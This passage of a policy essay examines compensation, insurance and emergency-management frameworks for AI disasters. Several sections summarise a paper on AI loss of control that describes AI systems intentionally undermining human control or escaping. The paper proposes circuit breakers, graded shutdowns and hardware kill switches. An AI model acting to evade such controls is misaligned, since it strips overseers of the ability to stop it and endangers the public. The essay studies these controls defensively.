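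Congress has promised to "thoroughly review" any accident whose damage exceeds both layers and to take the action needed for full and prompt compensation, but it has set no money aside. Fukushima's compensation bill is about $60 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, and the American pool would cover roughly a quarter of that.

The scheme pays quickly after smaller accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the insurers opened a local office within days and paid the living expenses of more than 3,000 people who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, all from the first layer of insurance.

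### An invented pool of ten AI developers

Trout (2024) proposes a similar regime for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for catastrophic events. They alone would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. Developers would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap their liability. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

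A version of the nuclear arrangement with fewer members might work as follows, using invented figures. Ten developers each buy $1 billion of private insurance, and each promises to contribute up to $3 billion more if any of them causes a disaster.

| Damage | Paid by the responsible developer's insurer | Paid by each of the ten developers | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
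| $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.9 billion | Nothing |
| $31 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $69 billion |

This pool would provide twice as much as the nuclear one but would be less reliable. If two members could not pay after the $10 billion disaster, the other eight would owe $1.125 billion each instead of $0.9 billion. A start-up with $500 million of annual revenue could not pay $3 billion, so contributions would have to depend on revenue or computing power. Several developers' models might also share a weakness, and an attacker who exploited it everywhere could cause losses several times the size of the pool in one month.

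Even the first $1 billion of cover could be hard to buy. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of that amount, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of catastrophe cover, and encouraging them to set up a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. If they did not, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. At a 10 per cent premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion.

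*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favours a mutual and would add catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn high interest, but if the disaster happens they lose their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. The interest rate also roughly indicates how likely investors think the disaster is. If they demand 5 percentage points more than on an otherwise identical safe bond, they probably put the yearly chance of losing everything at no more than about 5 per cent. Some of the 5 points would compensate them for uncertainty, which is likely to be large for AI.

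A government can enforce compulsory insurance without many inspectors. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how oil tankers need liability cover to dock at nearly all major oil ports, so a ship without it has little chance of trading. Cloud companies could similarly refuse to rent large numbers of AI chips to uninsured developers.

### Keeping insured developers careful

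Insurance can make people less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. In the hypothetical pool, a developer that causes $10 billion of damage pays $0.9 billion plus any increase in its premium, while its competitors pay $8.1 billion.

That gives the competitors a strong reason to check each other's safety. American nuclear companies do this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after Three Mile Island. Trout describes a case in which the institute's warnings to a company's board and to the regulator led to the removal of two top executives. Such checks would be harder for AI developers, because they would be letting rivals see their most valuable secrets. Most American nuclear companies at that time had regional monopolies, so they could show each other their plants without losing customers.

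Insurers could do the checking instead, but they may prefer cheaper ways to avoid claims. Under a negligence rule, a developer can often escape liability by showing that it met the industry's usual standard, so an insurer that covers the whole industry has little interest in raising that standard, as Trout acknowledges. Strict liability removes this problem because the insurer pays whether or not the developer met the standard. Trout accepts that pricing the risk will be very hard. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research.

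Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggests making developers pay for them in advance through punitive damages for smaller accidents. Suppose releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100,000 per release. Courts could charge the developer for this only after a small accident, which would happen about once in 1,000 releases, so they would have to add $100 million to the damages each time.

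Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections. Courts would have to guess the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened, and there may not be a suitable small accident to punish. The awards might also violate the constitutional right to due process, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damage, which is the ratio in this example. Finally, the extra $100 million would normally go to victims of the small accident, leaving nothing for victims of the catastrophe.

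Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort. Every developer above a set level of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on how dangerous experts think the run is. Developers know most about the danger but have a reason to understate it, so the government would use a survey method that rewards answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. If respondents expected 15 per cent to choose an answer and 30 per cent do, those who chose it earn a bonus. In theory, respondents then do best by answering honestly, as long as most others do too.

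This should encourage more care than the old federal nuclear fees, which depended only on a plant's maximum power. But Trout suggests using the fees for programmes such as safety research. If the government spends the money that way, taxpayers will have to pay the compensation after a disaster.

### Whether legislators will adopt any of this

A RAND study suggests that federal action is unlikely soon. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts in January and February 2025. Using the Delphi method, they asked the experts whether 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were desirable and feasible. The experts answered the same questions over three rounds and could revise their views after seeing how the group had answered.

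They were not very optimistic about any of the measures and became more sceptical about the feasibility of most as the rounds went on. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. They thought comprehensive federal measures unlikely within five to ten years.

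This is an objection to a national insurance pool, which would need Congress. It is a weaker objection to strict liability, because state courts and legislatures make most American liability law, and Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to concentrate on promising measures that don't need federal action. The study is also a poor guide to compensation, because the experts were asked which measures would make a catastrophe less likely. A fund that paid every victim within a week but deterred nobody would rate badly on that measure. The experts also answered more than a year before the incidents of 2026.

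### Harm from models that anyone can download

All these schemes require a company that can be made to pay. If a criminal downloads a free model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a water company, the victims may never learn which model it was. Even if they do, the EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into its own product is liable for the resulting harm, but that doesn't help these victims, because the criminal used the model directly.

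A law could make whoever published a model's weights strictly liable for the harm it causes. A large company might be able to pay, but a university laboratory could not. Insurers would probably refuse to cover a risk that can only grow after the customer has lost control of it. In practice, the rule would stop smaller organisations from publishing capable models. That may be right for a model that gives expert help with a weapon, but it would be a serious loss for most other models.

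In Britain, every motor insurer contributes to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. An AI fund could compensate people harmed by unidentified models in the same way, using a levy on the computing power used to train large models. Developers who keep their models closed would complain, with some justification, that they were paying for harm done with other companies' models.

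### Public money for public services

A water company or a county hospital cannot wait years for a court to award compensation. In May 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after criminals disabled the computers that handled its taxes and customs, and the US later gave it $25 million for cybersecurity. Governments usually pay for this kind of recovery, but their disaster laws were mostly written for physical damage.

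The main American law is the Stafford Act of 1988, which lets the president make two kinds of declaration. A major disaster is a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", a fire, flood or explosion. Declaring one makes available grants to households and money to rebuild roads, schools and public utilities, with the federal government normally paying at least 75 per cent. An emergency is any situation in which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. This definition is much wider, but the aid is mostly for immediate needs and does not cover permanent rebuilding. To spend more than $5 million on an emergency, the president must find that the need continues and report to Congress.

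The table applies the two definitions to four imagined AI incidents.

| Incident | Major disaster? | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cause a long blackout but nothing burns | Probably not | Yes, if the president sees a need |
| Agents tamper with a chemical plant and it explodes | Yes, if the damage is severe enough | Yes |
| A man releases a virus that a chatbot helped him make | Arguable | Yes |
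| Agents drain thousands of bank accounts | No | Possibly, but the aid would not replace the money |

A future president could arguably declare a major disaster under the Stafford Act for a man-made virus. In 2020 the president did so in every state for COVID-19, although the Act's list of natural catastrophes does not include epidemics. But somebody might object that a man-made virus is not natural.

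After lead contaminated the drinking water in Flint, Michigan, the governor asked for a major disaster declaration in January 2016. The federal government refused because the contamination was neither natural nor the result of a fire, flood or explosion. The president declared an emergency instead, which paid for bottled water and filters but not for new pipes. If an AI agent ruined a town's water treatment plant, the federal government would probably respond the same way.

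China's general emergency plan handles this better on paper, since its relief and reconstruction provisions also cover accidents, including cybersecurity incidents. Congress could get a similar result by adding the prolonged loss of an essential service to fire, flood and explosion, which can qualify for relief "regardless of cause". A town without water could then apply for help before anyone knew whether a storm, a criminal or an AI agent was responsible.

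## What the four phases gain and lose outside natural hazards

Congress could fix the Stafford Act by adding a few words to a list. It is less clear whether the four phases behind such laws (prevention or mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery) suit AI at all. American state officials popularised the phases in the 1970s, and disaster researchers have criticised them for decades, even when applied to floods and fires.

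### The quarrel over the phases

One problem with the phases is timing. In 1977 three American researchers, Haas, Kates and Bowden, divided a city's recovery into periods that each lasted about ten times as long as the one before. If the emergency lasted a week, the city would need about ten weeks to restore its services and 100 weeks to replace its buildings. According to *The Disaster Cycle*, a set of university lecture notes from CSULB, critics mostly accepted the order of the periods but disputed the tenfold increase in their length.

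*Reconsidering the phases of disaster* (Neal, 1997) reviewed how researchers had split disasters into periods and found many problems with treating those periods as distinct. One is that different groups can be in different phases at the same time. A hotel owner may have reopened while her cleaner is still sleeping in a school gym. If officials declare that the town is in recovery, they may close the gym while the cleaner still needs it.

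Firefighters can also be in more than one phase at once. Holley and McArthur (2022), in *PPRR and AIIMS*, describe a team at Katoomba, west of Sydney, during the bushfires of 2019–20. (PPRR is the Australian abbreviation for the four phases, and AIIMS is the Australasian version of the Incident Command System.) The team's crews were responding to one fire while preparing for two larger ones approaching from the north and south. As the threat eased, some staff moved on to recovery.

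Crondstedt asked in the title of a 2002 article whether PPRR was an outdated concept. According to Holley and McArthur, Crondstedt objected that the phases are about agencies more than communities. Other critics they cite want more attention to assessing and reducing risk before a disaster happens. *Stop going around in circles* (2021) reports a similar objection to drawing the phases as a circle, because the circle typically starts with one disaster and leads to another.

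Ellis (2012), a former fire chief who helped review the response to the Christchurch earthquake, thinks "prevention" is the wrong word for natural disasters. On this point the four phases fit technological risk better, because a company can decide not to train a model, while nobody can prevent an earthquake.

Defenders of the phases reply that they are a checklist of duties, which need not be carried out in order. The *Australian Emergency Management Arrangements Handbook* (AIDR, 2019), which sets out national principles, applies the phases to all hazards but says they are "not necessarily sequential". Holley and McArthur value the phases for showing where each agency's work belongs, and rely on the Australasian Inter-Service Incident Management System (AIIMS) for the practical method. Birnbaum, Daily and O'Rourke (2015) distinguish stages, which follow one another, from phases, which may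 overlap. They still plot the phases against time, because people evaluating a disaster need to know what responders did and when.

The defence of the four phases as a checklist is convincing, but a checklist doesn't specify when an official should close the gym. Any law that attaches money or powers to a phase therefore also needs a trigger.

### What the checklist adds for AI

The four phases are useful mainly because they expose work nobody has taken on. A planner who listed the duties in each phase and tried to name someone responsible for each would soon notice, for example, that nobody has to pay the hospital.

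However, people can fill a recovery phase with something easier than recovery. Zhang and colleagues, like TC260's guide, fill the last phase with learning from the incident. Fire and flood agencies have the same weakness. Holley and McArthur point out how few activities a 2021 Australian diagram lists under recovery, more than forty years after the four phases appeared. An explicit recovery phase makes missing duties easy to see, but somebody still has to assign them.

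A shared vocabulary should also help a fire chief, a health official and an AI engineer plan together, provided each plan defines its terms. So far they often use the same words to mean different things. "Recovery", for instance, can mean rebuilding a town or just restarting an AI agent. FEMA has also changed its own terms, replacing "preparedness" with "protection". A blogger at Government Technology, a trade publication, objects to that change and advises colleagues to stick to the common four phases.

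The phases also give exercise organisers a reason to rehearse more than the crisis itself. The scenario in RAND's robot exercise ended a week after the first attack, so participants never had to decide who could restart the machines or who would compensate their owners. An exercise that began on day 30 would test those decisions and cost no more to run.

But a checklist cannot make agencies cooperate. Under AIIMS they accept one commander during a fire, but the team disbands afterwards and each agency returns to its own priorities. Prevention then depends on bodies such as the Bush Fire Co-ordinating Committee in New South Wales, which cannot make its members comply. Holley and McArthur propose a permanent team, backed by law, to coordinate prevention, preparedness and recovery across the government. *Emergency management for the twenty-first century* (2015) likewise criticises emergency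 management for concentrating on events. AI agencies would have the same problem if they worked together only during incidents, because much prevention and nearly all compensation happen at other times.

### Where a flood is a poor guide

A flood covers a known area, starts when the water rises and ends when it drains away. The break-in at Services Australia had no disaster area, and even OpenAI did not document it for 54 days. The end of an incident can be just as unclear. The sociologist Kai Erikson observed in *A New Species of Trouble* (1994) that after many toxic accidents nobody sounds an all-clear, because people cannot tell whether the poison has gone. A hospital that has had an AI agent in its computers could be equally unsure whether the agent has gone.

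Like technological disasters, epidemics cross borders and fade out without a clear end date, and health agencies still use the four phases to plan for them. Because the end is unclear, recovery often has to start before anyone can say the danger is over.

Unlike a flood, an AI system may also react to the people trying to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control. In an accidental case, agents might interact faster than people can supervise them, though no agent is trying to escape. The paper recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, because the danger may stop once the systems are disconnected. For an adversary, it recommends increasingly severe measures, with each kept in place until officials have verified that the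 threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher adds a step between containment and recovery called threat neutralisation. Flood crews need no such step, but officials who reconnect networks without removing the system that caused the trouble may face the same emergency again. Responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary, and his framework does not cover detection or verification. Until they know, it makes sense to use measures that suit both, such as isolating the system.

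Ownership also differs. In most countries a public agency reads the river gauges, but a single AI company may own the model, the logs and the only equipment on which anyone can test what happened. The company may also expect victims to sue. This affects every phase, because regulators need the company's help to judge the safeguards, commanders need it to stop an agent, and investigators need it to find the cause.

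AI companies own both the hazard and much of the evidence about it. The four phases do not address this, but a government that uses them still can. Chemical companies are in the same position, and Seveso III gives inspectors access to their plants. For each phase, a planner working on AI could ask who holds the information and who can demand it.

### Too fast for a decision, or too slow for an alarm

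On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell several per cent in about five minutes. An automatic pause stopped trading in one futures market for only five seconds, but prices steadied when trading resumed. No official could have studied the problem and ordered a halt that quickly.

Gruetzemacher compares fast failures among AI agents to such crashes, and cites trading halts, automatic grid disconnection and reactor shutdown systems as models for stopping such failures. People still decide when to stop the system, but they do so beforehand by choosing the threshold that triggers the stop. Most of the response phase then becomes part of preparedness. NIST worries that ordinary life cycles could break down, and this is one way that could happen.

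Choosing the threshold is hard. The American market-wide trading halt did not trigger in the 2010 crash, and regulators later lowered its first threshold from a 10 per cent fall to 7 per cent. Gruetzemacher wants a circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default if the breaker itself is compromised. That is sensible for a research agent, but hospital staff would first need a safe way to work without the system.

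Slow harms cause the opposite problem. Gruetzemacher uses "slow capture" for a loss of meaningful human control that happens gradually over years, as whole sectors come to depend on AI, people lose their skills and oversight weakens. No single event would prompt an emergency response. He classes slow capture as accidental and recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases, but he doesn't explain what a breaker should measure.

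Drought shows that an emergency system can handle slow harm if someone sets a measurable threshold for action. The US Department of Agriculture has a fast procedure for declaring a county a disaster area after eight consecutive weeks of severe drought during the growing season. A health regulator could similarly have hospitals work without AI for one day a year and record how many succeed. If fewer than, say, 80 per cent did, the regulator would have to act. Acting would be politically harder than with drought, because people benefit from AI while they become dependent on it, whereas farmers don't benefit from drought.

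### Costly to recover from, or impossible

Gruetzemacher takes his definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which uses the term only when nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and regaining control would be impossible or come at extreme cost. This definition is narrower than those in much of the literature because it excludes failures that a developer can easily fix.

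He argues that if regaining control is extremely costly, governments need plans for containment, neutralisation and recovery. If it is impossible, such plans are useless by definition, and all the useful work comes before control is lost. He adds in a footnote that an impossible case need not end in extinction, but could leave humanity permanently marginalised.

For the costly cases he grades containment by how much it disrupts:

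| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting network links, denying access to computing power | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing up national networks |
| 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

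Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of containment is justified once an incident has done about as much damage as the containment would. Officials would wait too long if they took this rule literally. Suppose an incident has caused $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and a Class 1 shutdown would stop it at a cost of $20 billion. Under the rule, officials would act on the fifth day, when the damage reached $32 billion, for a total loss of $52 billion. Acting at once would have cost $21 billion. Officials should instead compare the cost of a shutdown with the damage it is likely to prevent, although they will have to guess at both.

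A Class 2 shutdown, one of the most extreme measures, could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore wants extremely high-confidence verification first, but concedes that officials may not be able to get it quickly.

His distinction between costly and impossible recovery is still useful because it shows where a recovery plan would be worthless. But responders can't rely on it during a crisis, because nobody will be able to tell them that control is gone for good. If they give up too soon, they may make a costly recovery impossible.

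The boundary also depends on what people build beforehand. Gruetzemacher would require robots to get regular cryptographic permission from hardware that humans control, and software could not override the check. Power stations would have a physical shutdown that nobody could bypass through a computer network, and restarting them would take two people. Each measure could let humans regain control in a case where they otherwise couldn't.

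Gruetzemacher calls this kind of resilience politically easier than slowing AI development. That may be true of a switch at a power station, but manufacturers and governments around the world would have to agree on a rule for every robot. He acknowledges that many of these measures may do little unless countries adopt them widely, and that it is unclear who could run such an effort.

He also wants countries to prepare for the harm that containment itself would do by securing food, medicine and backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown when they needed one. This proposal is easier to support because the same supplies would help in a long blackout from any other cause. The framework is still a set of definitions and proposals that nobody has tested in a real loss of control.

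### Fire-resistant buildings or fire escapes

Researchers also disagree about which phase should get the most attention. Zhang and colleagues prefer measures that stop an AI catastrophe from starting, which they liken to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents will persist whatever developers do, so companies and countries should get better at withstanding them.

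Jackson relies on Charles Perrow's argument in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable when the parts of a system interact in ways nobody can foresee and there is too little slack to correct an error. Companies are now adding unpredictable agents to power grids, supply chains and other systems that already fit this description.

Other researchers have questioned Perrow's pessimism. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found organisations that ran complex, dangerous systems with very few accidents. But those organisations, unlike AI companies, had years of practice with equipment that changed slowly. Jackson's argument also depends only on the weaker claim that incidents will continue, which news reports since 2024 support.

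He then argues that resilience can be a competitive advantage, because a country's advantage depends on the benefit left after paying for the damage. In his example, a country that adopts advanced AI later than the leader, but has costs 5 per cent lower, eventually overtakes it. He gives no dollar amounts, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the leader gets $100 billion a year in benefits and bears $98 billion in costs, a net gain of $2 billion. A rival starts five years later with the same benefits but costs of $93.1 billion, so it gains $6.9 billion a year. Its total net gain matches the leader's about two years after it starts.

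The result depends heavily on the costs being nearly as large as the benefits. If the leader's costs were only $10 billion, the same 5 per cent saving would be worth $0.5 billion a year, and the rival would take about 900 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when incidents are small. The argument for it is then that it protects the people who get hurt.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different events in mind. Zhang and colleagues write about catastrophes, while Jackson concentrates on the many possible futures in which incidents do serious damage without threatening human survival. Jackson has the better argument for harm that a society can recover from, because people have already been hurt despite the developers' precautions. If control would be impossible to regain, response plans would not help, and prevention has to come first. Prevention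 and response still compete for staff and political attention.

Many of Jackson's proposals resemble firebreaks, in that they limit how far damage spreads. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake over one spare part doesn't produce thousands of orders. Someone who lets an agent manage their money can keep a second account that the agent can't access. Data centre operators can learn to isolate one customer's system without shutting down the rest, and infrastructure companies can keep a way to run without AI.

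These measures are mostly cheap, except the last, because a manual system needs equipment and trained staff that may not be used for years. They also have what Jackson calls a weakest-link problem. A company that protects itself can still lose money when a careless supplier's agent fails, so it may decide that protection is not worth buying. American businesses had the same worry about terrorism after September 2001. Jackson suggests collaboration between businesses or leadership from government. Government leadership seems more reliable, because a company can leave a voluntary scheme when money is short.

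### Two other ways to divide the work

FEMA's five areas overlap, and preparedness supports all of them, which partly answers Neal's objection to sequential phases. But the areas fit AI awkwardly because federal planners reserve "prevention" for stopping terrorist attacks. Stopping someone from using a chatbot to make a virus would count as prevention, but keeping an AI agent from escaping would probably count as protection. A developer would have to divide one set of safeguards between two areas.

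Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg proposed a different scheme in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from reaching a global scale, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

chance that it starts × chance that it then becomes global × chance that it then kills everyone.

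If each of the three layers has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Halving any one of these chances halves the total risk, so a government should look for the layer where this costs least. Improving a layer that almost always fails does little. If response to a threat fails 98 per cent of the time, reducing that to 96 per cent lowers the total risk by only about 2 per cent, whereas cutting the failure rate of prevention from 2 to 1 per cent would halve the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers.

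The three layers are more useful than the four phases for deciding how to spend money on the worst threats, though the probabilities for AI are guesses. They are poorly suited to almost everything else an emergency manager does. A cyberattack that closed fifty hospitals would not affect the result unless it made extinction more likely, and none of the layers includes compensation. An agency responsible for both kinds of event could use the three layers to set priorities for extreme threats and the four phases to assign duties.

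### Four cases against the four phases

The table shows how much useful work each phase contains for four kinds of AI harm. "Full" means established methods exist, even if some countries neglect them. "Partial" means important duties have no owner or no proven method, and "empty" means there is nothing to do in that phase. The ratings are judgements, but they fit the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, which found a larger gap in preparedness for loss of control than for biological attacks or cyberattacks.

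| Case | Prevention and mitigation | Preparedness | Response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided epidemic | Partial: checks on DNA orders help, but users get round model safeguards | Full: hospital plans, stocks and exercises | Partial: health agencies treat patients, but tracing other users of the model often has no owner | Partial: services can reopen, but victims may be unable to prove the model's role |
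| Cyberattack | Full: software fixes and separate networks | Full: offline backups and practice on paper | Full: cyber teams already do this work | Partial: technicians can restore systems, but many losses go unpaid |
| Loss of control | Partial: nobody knows how often the safeguards fail | Partial: few governments have powers or trained teams ready | Partial if control is costly to regain, empty if it is impossible | Partial if control is costly to regain, empty if it is impossible |
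| Gradual harm | Partial: organisations can limit their dependence and keep manual skills | Partial: possible once someone chooses a measure and a threshold | Empty, unless crossing a threshold starts a duty to act | Partial: retraining and support, mostly through ordinary social policy |
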